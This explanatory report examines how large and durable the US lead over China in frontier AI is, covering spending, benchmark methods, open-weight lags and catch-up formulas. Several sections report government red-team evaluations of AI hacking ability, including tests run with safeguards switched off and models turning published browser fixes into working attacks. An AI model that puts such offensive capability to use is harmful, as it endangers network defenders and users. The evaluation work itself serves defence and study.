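# Can a country keep its lead in frontier AI when capabilities spread quickly?

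## What a national lead in AI consists of

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. According to an index of the industry kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. A national lead is the number of months between the leader reaching some level of capability and the follower (the country behind, or its best developer) reaching the same level. New advances at the frontier lengthen the lead, while diffusion (the spread of a capability by any route from those who had it first to others) shortens it.

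Politicians and journalists also use "lead" to mean other things, such as owning more data centres or having more AI users. Knowing what goes into a model makes it easier to see how these kinds of lead are related.

### How developers make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of many simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. Anyone with a finished model's weights and the necessary hardware can run it.

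The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet. A language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and developers use its errors to adjust the weights slightly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but works poorly as an assistant.

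Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers show it worked examples of the behaviour they want, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's good attempts at a task and penalises bad ones. Human raters sometimes judge the attempts, but in mathematics and programming a computer can do so by checking the answer or running the code, which lets the model practise on an enormous scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence dates from before December 2025, says post-training needs only a moderate amount of compute (processing power from specialised chips). That may already be out of date, because models that work as agents learn by trying tasks repeatedly in real or simulated software environments, and the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, expects this practice to take more and more compute.

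To deploy a model, the developer wraps it in software, such as a chat window, web search and filters against harmful requests, and runs it in data centres. Every answer uses compute, and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more. Since early 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from this extra computation during use, so a country needs plenty of chips to run models as well as to train them. The developer can keep the model's weights and sell access over the internet, or it can publish them as open weights for anyone to download, run and modify, which cannot be undone.

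### What the work needs

Developers need compute, data, skilled people and the money to pay for them. They also need algorithmic insights, which are ideas about architecture, data or training that give more capability from the same compute. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and compute takes the largest share. Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic, an American developer at the frontier, and of two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

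| Millions of US dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for running models | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |

Compute makes up about 70% of expenses at Anthropic, 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and the companies' figures cover different periods, so these shares are safer to compare than the totals.

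Most research compute goes into finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs of released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Over slightly later periods, the share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. A follower that learns from the leader which ideas work can skip many of the failed experiments and, in principle, repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. If followers save in this way, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute than of the leader's. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies.

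The inputs also differ in how easily they cross a border. An algorithmic insight is easy to reuse once someone has explained it, and people can change employers. Some data comes from the leader's own models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation makes catching up cheaper, but it cannot advance the frontier by itself because it requires a stronger model. Chips are harder to share because each works in one place at a time and US export controls limit which ones Chinese firms can buy.

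### Models, capacity and use

Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) scores countries on separate indices for frontier models, infrastructure and diffusion, meaning everyday use. According to Help Net Security's summary of that work, *The next tech divide is written in AI diffusion*, model builders, infrastructure builders and AI users are advancing at different speeds. America's standing varies a good deal across the indices.

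A lead measured in months is a lead in models. It gives the leading country's firms, and its government if the firms cooperate, first access to a new model's capabilities. Their computing capacity determines how many copies they can run and how many users they can serve.

The United States has a very large advantage in the capacity to build and run models, which depends mainly on chips, electricity and capital. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion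 for the whole year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Even so, frontier developers use only a minority of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which estimates the total at the equivalent of 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

More money does not buy a proportionally better model. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but a performance gap of 2.7%. This comparison somewhat overstates the mismatch between spending and performance. Private investment excludes public money, such as the $138 billion national venture fund that Chan describes, whose targets include robotics. And a few percentage points on a test can represent many months of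 work if scores cluster near the top.

The United States does less well in everyday use of AI. Microsoft ranked it 24th in the world for the second half of 2025, with 28.3% of working-age people using AI, and concluded that leading in models and infrastructure does not by itself bring wide adoption. By the second quarter of 2026, the share had risen to 33.0% and the rank to 21st, according to Microsoft figures reported by the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%*. The United Arab Emirates stood at 70.1% and Singapore at 64.3%. China was behind all three when Microsoft first published its estimates, with 15.4% against 26.3% for the United States, according to *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (Waters, 2026).

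These percentages measure how many people use AI, but Beijing's plans are mostly about using it in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government services. Chan argues that China is running "several different AI races", in efficiency, adoption and physical machines such as robots, and that its policymakers are not chiefly trying to be first to human-level general AI. If that is right, a country could be months behind in models and still gain more from AI in manufacturing, which a count of users would not show.

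Another part of a national lead is how widely the country's models are used around the world. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July 2026 the top five models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, were all Chinese. Yet Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Cheap and free models can spread widely without bringing in the revenue needed to buy the next round of chips.

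### The companies behind the two countries

Three American companies lead frontier AI: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. All three keep the weights of their strongest models private.

The main Chinese developers publish weights far more readily. They include Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes Kimi; DeepSeek, whose models share its name; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group that makes Qwen; and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which makes GLM. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists all four model families among the important open-weight ones and contrasts them with Claude and GPT, which customers can reach only through the developers' own services. Epoch AI's list of notable Chinese companies also includes ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and MiniMax. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single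 lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of serious competitors in a group whose membership keeps changing. A setback at one Chinese developer is therefore weak evidence about whether China will keep up.

A national lead is the gap between one country's best model and another's, whichever companies make them. A company's lead over its nearest competitor can be much smaller. The commentator She Zongming (2026) recounts in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took turns in the lead in September and October 2026. The three were still close in early December on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. Qi reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 62 each.

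Because the three American companies are so close, one of them may feel that it has no time to spare even when the country does. If it paused alone, its American rivals would probably pass it within weeks or months, while the national lead would hardly change. If all three paused, the national lead would shrink for as long as Chinese developers kept advancing.

Not every American developer shares in the lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated in December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Such comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about the systems companies use only internally.

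### Why the question stays open

Opinion about the American lead has swung repeatedly in two years. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and which Epoch AI presumes cost a fraction as much to develop. American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value.

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's commanding lead was gone. It also reported that Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of training on millions of exchanges with American models. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. The article also covered a new model from Alibaba, which owns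 Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post.

By autumn the Americans had apparently pulled ahead again. Qi found no Chinese model in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index, with Kimi K3.1 Pro twelfth on 47 points. But Artificial Analysis had revised its tests in late October, and the same model ranked fourth with 55 points on the earlier version (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Qi thinks the newer tests are closer to real work and may have exposed a gap that the older ones hid. That is plausible, but it means that some of the apparent decline comes from the change in tests. Other reports from that autumn contradict each other. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at a record low of about 3%. Seven weeks later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported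 that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

Claims about the lead differ too widely for the latest headline to settle them. Judging whether the lead can last starts with measuring it in months, using the same tests for both sides. The next step is to trace how capabilities spread, because what a follower gets from research papers, open weights, distillation, recruits and spies largely determines how fast it catches up. How much of the advantage might persist depends on what does not spread, and compute is the obvious candidate. A government or a company can then decide whether to keep racing or give up part of its lead to work on safety.

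## Measuring the lead in months

To measure a lead in months, an analyst chooses a set of tests, uses the results to place every model on one scale, and finds when the leader first reached the follower's present level. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) calculates the gap as D − T, where D is the date the follower released its model and T is the earliest date any proprietary model scored at least as high. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and it scored 51 points on a general index. The gap was 3.4 months, measured from the date OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level.

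Other testers have estimated that the same model is four to seven months behind. Their estimates differ because they used different tests, put different amounts of effort into getting the best performance from each model, and counted from different dates.

### Placing models on one scale

No single test can track the lead for long. Most models fail nearly all of a new test, and a few years later most models pass nearly all of it, so the scores hardly separate models at either stage. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* uses different tests for each period and sets the best result in each period to 100. This ranks models within a period but does not put models from different periods on the same scale.

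The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), solves the problem with item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations. Models are the students and tasks are the questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model completes the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. This version of the theory is called one-parameter because difficulty is the only property of a task it includes. CAISI fits θ and δ to the whole record of successes and failures, which in May 2026 covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

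Under this formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their capability. A given lead on the scale therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds.

In the May evaluation OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested, scored 800. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 had 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times the odds of completing any given task. The effect on the chance of success depends on the task:

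| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds | GPT-5.5 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 58% |
| Medium | 50% | 93% |
| Easy | 95% | 99.6% |

The distance between the models is the same in every row, but the gap in percentage points shrinks from 48 to less than 5. Real tests show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but on PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%. So nobody can convert a percentage gap, such as the 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index or China Daily's 3%, into months without knowing how hard the tests were.

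CAISI converts the gap in points to months by finding an earlier American model with a score similar to DeepSeek's. It found GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so it put the lag at eight months. If the American frontier climbed 460 points in that time, it rose by nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, the margin of error on DeepSeek's score, 28 points either way, equals only about half a month.

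The choice of tests matters far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its technical report, V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Eight months is therefore the better estimate of general capability. But that estimate depends on CAISI's decision to weight five domains equally, and V4 Pro was weak in two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning. CAISI is also part of one of the two competing governments, which is a reason to look for other measurements.

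A single capability score also hides how much a model's ability varies between tasks. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model outscored GPT-5 on a mathematics contest, 93% to 92%, but scored only 40% on a set of hacking challenges, compared with GPT-5's 74%.

### Public tests and held-out tests

Epoch AI's capabilities index also combines many benchmarks into one score, and it has produced some of the lowest estimates. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by 3.5 months on average since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it repeated the analysis for the year so far and found a gap of four months. That is well within the earlier interval, so the two results are weak evidence that the gap grew.

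Epoch's rule for catching up favors open models, because one can score slightly lower than a leading model and still count as its equal. For each day of the period, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Epoch AI also warns that its index probably understates the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the training data. Keeping the questions private removes most of that advantage. In the spring of 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Tuning is the most likely explanation for the difference, but perhaps not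 the only one. The private tests may have measured different skills, and to keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the pattern, since its results on PortBench and the other test with non-public questions were among its worst. GLM-5.2 does too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. This was an apparent gain of two months on DeepSeek's model in a single spring, but some of it probably came from the change of tests. The July evaluation left out abstract reasoning, in which V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points. On PortBench, the only capability test in the new list with non-public questions, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro.

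### Tests of hacking ability

Governments have studied hacking more closely than any other AI skill, because a capable open model makes it available to anyone with the hardware. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that open models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. A month earlier, AISI official Andrew Strait had given a figure of 5 to 7 months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

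The range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. In one, models attempted 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five tries at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the other, models had to carry out a complete 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether models get stuck because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

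Taking one model at a time removes the effect of the calendar and leaves only the effect of the tests:

| Lag in months | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own choice of tests | – | 2 |
| General index, by yaroslavvb's method | 3.4 | – |
| Separate hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 | 5 |
| Hacking overall (CAISI) | 4 | – |
| All domains (CAISI) | 6 | 8 |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | just under 7 | more than 7 |

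Both models look closest to the frontier on public or short tests, and furthest from it on long pieces of work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open models can look strong yet generalise less well to unfamiliar work. Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in this claim, but the results in the table are consistent with it.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model that prompted talk in July 2026 that the American lead had vanished, showed the same unevenness. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it within three points of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on its general index. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed a week later. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to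 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious kind of attack lets the intruder run any code on the victim's machine. The American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

The two institutes did not convert these results into months, and a large gap in scores can reflect a short gap in time. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in scores in April 2026, when it tested GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A follower only a few months behind such a jump will score much lower until it makes the same jump. Two weeks before the joint test, CAISI had given GPT-5.5 about 41% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 had still not matched that model, which was twelve weeks older, so a rough lower bound on the lead is twelve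 weeks. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is unusually uncertain because it rests on this one benchmark. The Decoder suggests that distillation is one reason the scores are uneven, since Anthropic blocks the answers that could teach a copier advanced hacking.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed two more estimates by the autumn. In September, open models trailed by about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning, in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on an index of hacking ability.

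### The gap in December 2026

The most useful figures for the end of 2026 come from Artificial Analysis, which publishes two indices. Its Intelligence Index compares current models and changes whenever the tests become too easy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that the best models had mastered and gave more weight to held-out questions. Its Progress Index keeps models from different years on a common scale, so Raschka used it to calculate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 93 days. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, the level of the older Claude Fable 5.1.

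Press accounts of how far Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best models seem to conflict. In October, *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) put it three points behind Claude Opus 5.5, 55 to 58. In December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a deficit of 11 to 12 points. Qi's scores put it 15 to 18 points behind the best models of the three American companies. Schock's figure predates the revision of the tests in late October, while Qi's scores come after both the revision and the release of stronger American models. The EconoTimes figure matches neither set of scores. Points from different versions of the tests are not comparable, so we cannot tell from these figures whether Kimi K3.1 Pro gained or lost ground during the autumn.

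Even the 93-day figure depends on the choice of dates. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level around 1 September. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, so China took 52 days to reach that level in public. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, so the world waited 64 days for a copy that anyone could download. Raschka calculated the gap on 3 December. Moonshot had released nothing better by then, so the best open model's abilities were 93 days old. This last figure grows by a day every day and drops with each new release, so a headline written just after a Chinese launch will nearly always show a smaller gap than one written just before.

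The measured lag also depends on which older model is used for comparison, because capabilities rise in steps as new models are released. In the data Epoch AI published in May, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was more than eight months behind if matched to GPT-5, the closer of the two in score, but five months behind if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro. CAISI compares models with the most similar older model, so its estimates tend towards the longer lag.

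All these methods measure gaps that have already closed. Nobody yet knows how long a Chinese developer will need to match Claude Fable 5.2's 368 points.

### Open models, Chinese models and testing effort

Most of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, whereas a national lead compares countries. The two comparisons gave similar answers in 2026, when the best open models were Chinese, but they differed earlier. Epoch AI's average lag since 2023 is seven months for Chinese models, but its October 2025 estimate for open models was three months. One reason is that some of the best open models used to be American. For a time in 2024, Epoch rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B level with the world's best closed model. The lag for open models can also be longer than the lag for Chinese models, because Chinese developers do not publish everything. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its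 own service, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was also closed for twelve days in the autumn of 2026. If Chinese companies stop releasing weights, the gap between open and closed models could widen while China keeps pace.

Scores also depend on how hard testers work to draw out a model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. AISI made no special effort with the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10% worse in mathematics without a prompt Z.ai had written for the purpose. That is a large drop near the top of a test, where a fall from 95% to 90% on a task halves the odds of success. On CAISI's scale, this is worth about 135 points, or more than two months of American progress at the pace of early 2026. Mathematics is only one of several domains, so the effect on the overall lag is smaller.

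Both institutes arranged to switch off the American models' external safeguards, which normally block dangerous requests, so the tests measured the models' maximum hacking ability. Ordinary customers cannot get that much hacking help from these models.

Testers usually allow each model the same amount of text rather than the same amount of money. According to AISI, one run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for each attempt with the American one. Extra attempts add little to the chance of success if a model always stalls at the same step, but they add a good deal with a model like Kimi K3, which completed the whole attack in one of ten tries.

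### Models that outsiders cannot test

Developers finish their models before outsiders can test them, and they keep some of them for internal use. The lead in what the two countries can actually build is

true lead = measured lead + leader's delay − follower's delay,

where each delay is the time between reaching a capability internally and releasing it. Suppose the measured lead is four months. If American developers hold a capability for three months before release and Chinese developers hold it for one, the true lead is six months. If both sides wait equally long, the delays cancel out.

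Epoch AI expects that correcting for the delay between developing a model and releasing it would lengthen the American lead, because the leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. That is plausible, but Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and outsiders don't know either country's delay well. A developer's capabilities can also advance without a new model appearing on a list of releases. In May 2026, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed, in three of ten attempts, a simulated attack that no model had solved before.

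A change in these delays can look like a change in the lead. If American companies start waiting longer to release their best models, the public gap will narrow and commentators will report that China is catching up, even if the true lead is growing. Hurrying a release has the opposite effect.

### Choosing an estimate

People who defend computer networks need to know how soon anyone will be able to run today's best hacking capabilities without safeguards. That depends on the gap in hacking tests between the best closed model and the best open one from any country. The best estimates are AISI's 4 to 7 months and Epoch's 6 to 7 months, and a cautious defender should plan for four. Defenders should watch particular abilities as well as the average. In July, Kimi K3 could not gain full control of a target with any of the 41 Chrome flaws. By the end of October, according to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3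 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

A company choosing a model cares about what is on sale and what it costs. The lag of two to three months on the Progress Index is a reasonable guide for this purpose, but the company would do better to test the models on its own work, since public benchmarks overstate the ability of some models. Price may matter more than the lag. Depending on the task, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than the American model of similar ability that CAISI compared it with.

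A government judging the national balance should compare American models with the best Chinese model, open or closed, on held-out tests and long tasks. CAISI's figures of six to eight months come closest to this comparison, but the more recent one is for GLM-5.2, which came out before Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. The government should also ask American developers what they have not released, because it can learn how long they take to release a model even if it has to guess how long Chinese developers take.

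Anyone thinking of slowing down needs to forecast how long the follower would take to catch up from today. Past gaps are only a starting point for that forecast, especially if progress is speeding up, because more progress then happens in a month than it used to.

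## Working out how fast a follower catches up

The simplest useful model for forecasting how long the next catch-up will take has two quantities, the follower's deficit in effective compute and how fast the frontier's effective compute grows. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. A developer can double it by using twice as many chips or by finding a way to train an equally good model with half the computation.

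### A formula for the lag

Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute, that the frontier's effective compute grows g-fold a year, and that the follower always has 1/k as much as the leader. The follower is then where the leader was L years ago, when the leader's effective compute was smaller by a factor of g^L. Setting g^L equal to k gives

L = ln k / ln g.

A tenfold deficit is a reasonable starting point. Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as Z.ai on compute for research and training in 2025, if Z.ai kept up its first-half rate all year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If better algorithms add a threefold gain each year, g is 15 and the lag is ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. If algorithms improve twentyfold a year instead, g is 100 and the lag is six months.

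| Leader's advantage in effective compute (k) | Lag in months if g = 15 | Lag in months if g = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 15.1 | 8.9 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, large changes in compute produce small changes in the lag. At g = 15, doubling the leader's advantage adds about three months, whether the advantage starts at twofold or fifteenfold.

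A given gap in effective compute also equals fewer months when progress is faster, because the frontier grows more each month. A frontier that grows 15-fold a year gains 25% in a month, and one that grows 100-fold gains 47%. If a lead falls from ten months to six as growth speeds up, the follower may therefore still be about as far behind in effective compute.

High values of g are worth trying. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A six-month lag used to mean a gap of 3 points and now means a gap of 7. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well 13 of OpenAI's base models predict text from the company's own code. The models' error has fallen about seven times faster since early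 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This result does not translate directly into a value of g, but it makes 15 look low.

The value of k depends on who is competing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. That fivefold advantage corresponds to a lead of seven months at g = 15, but the group's scenario gives the United States a lead of only three to six months through 2028. The lead is smaller because many companies share America's chips. In the scenario, China concentrates 10% of the world's compute in one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. That company therefore has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, which the formula converts to a lead of two or three months.

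### Adding a delay for ideas

So far the model assumes that the follower has the leader's algorithms, but in practice insights reach it late. Let c be the leader's advantage in physical compute, a the yearly gain from algorithms, and d the delay in years. The leader's algorithms improve by a factor of a^d during the delay, so k = c × a^d and

L = (ln c + d ln a) / ln g.

With a = 3 and g = 15, a follower with a tenfold shortage of chips lags by 10.2 months, or by 12.6 months if insights reach it six months late. The six-month delay adds only 2.4 months to the lag because algorithms provide about 40% of the frontier's growth, measured in logarithms. Insights would have to arrive 25 months late to add as much to the lag as the chip shortage does. Between companies with similar amounts of compute, such as the three American leaders, nearly all of the lag would come from the delay in insights.

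Faster algorithmic progress makes secrecy more valuable relative to chips. With a = 20 and g = 100, a nine-month delay sets a follower back as much as a tenfold shortage of chips.

This version of the formula assumes that a follower can make up for any missing insight with more chips. But some ideas may have no practical substitute, in which case the follower cannot reach the capability until it has learned the idea and trained a model with it, however many chips it owns. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. The lag is then either the compute lag or the time the idea takes to leak plus three months, whichever is longer. For a follower with a ten-month compute lag, waiting for the idea lengthens the lag only if the leak takes more than seven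 months, whereas almost any wait lengthens it for a follower with a three-month compute lag.

SemiAnalysis describes a cycle that fits this picture, in which a frontier developer finds something new and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the next period, when models began to work as agents, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Either faster leakage or faster frontier progress could explain the shorter times. If the deficit stays constant, the formula gives the same fall when g rises from 15 to between about 45 and 120, so catch-up times can shorten considerably without the follower getting any closer in effective compute.

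### Own progress and borrowed progress

A follower's algorithms improve partly through its own research and partly through what it learns from the leader. Suppose its own research moves at a fraction s of the leader's pace. Without borrowing, it would fall behind by another 1 − s years every year. Borrowing wins back some of this ground, and wins back more when the follower is further behind, because there is more to copy. If it recovers ground at a rate of β × d a year, the delay settles where the losses and gains balance:

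d = (1 − s) / β.

Very different followers can end up with the same lag. A follower whose own research runs at half the leader's pace but which borrows quickly (s = 0.5, β = 1) will be six months behind in algorithms. So will one whose research runs at 90% of the leader's pace but which borrows slowly (s = 0.9, β = 0.2). If borrowing stopped, the first would fall another six months behind every year, and the second just over one month. It is therefore impossible to tell from the measured lag alone which kind of follower China is.

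Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute invent more than those with a lot. A shortage of chips pushes developers towards efficient methods, and DeepSeek has produced several. But testing ideas takes compute, and the richest companies can also pay more for researchers. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Google developed the transformer (the design behind modern language models), and OpenAI developed reasoning models. The AI Futures Project adds that having more researchers helps less than it seems, because they all need compute for experiments. In its model, multiplying the number of top researchers by a thousand speeds up progress only 25-fold. On this evidence, s is probably below 1 for Chinese developers as a group, though nobody has measured it.

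Borrowing cannot take a follower past the leader, and it narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. American companies also read Chinese papers and study Chinese open models, and if both sides adopt the same efficiency technique, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold.

A borrowed idea can be worth less to the follower than to the leader. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If the benefit grows evenly between those sizes, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute gains about 3.1-fold when the leader gains fourfold. The tenfold deficit then becomes thirteenfold, which adds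 about a month to the lag at g = 15.

### Why old capabilities spread while a lead persists

It is easy to assume that if a capability soon becomes cheap, the country that had it first must lose its lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this doesn't follow. They describe how well a developer can convert money into performance. A budget i buys an amount of compute f_h(i), which depends on the price of hardware, and algorithms turn that compute into performance:

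p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same budget buys more performance every year. Any given level of performance therefore costs less, and more developers can reach it (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same progress also lets every developer, including the one with the largest budget, do more with the budget it already has (the performance effect).

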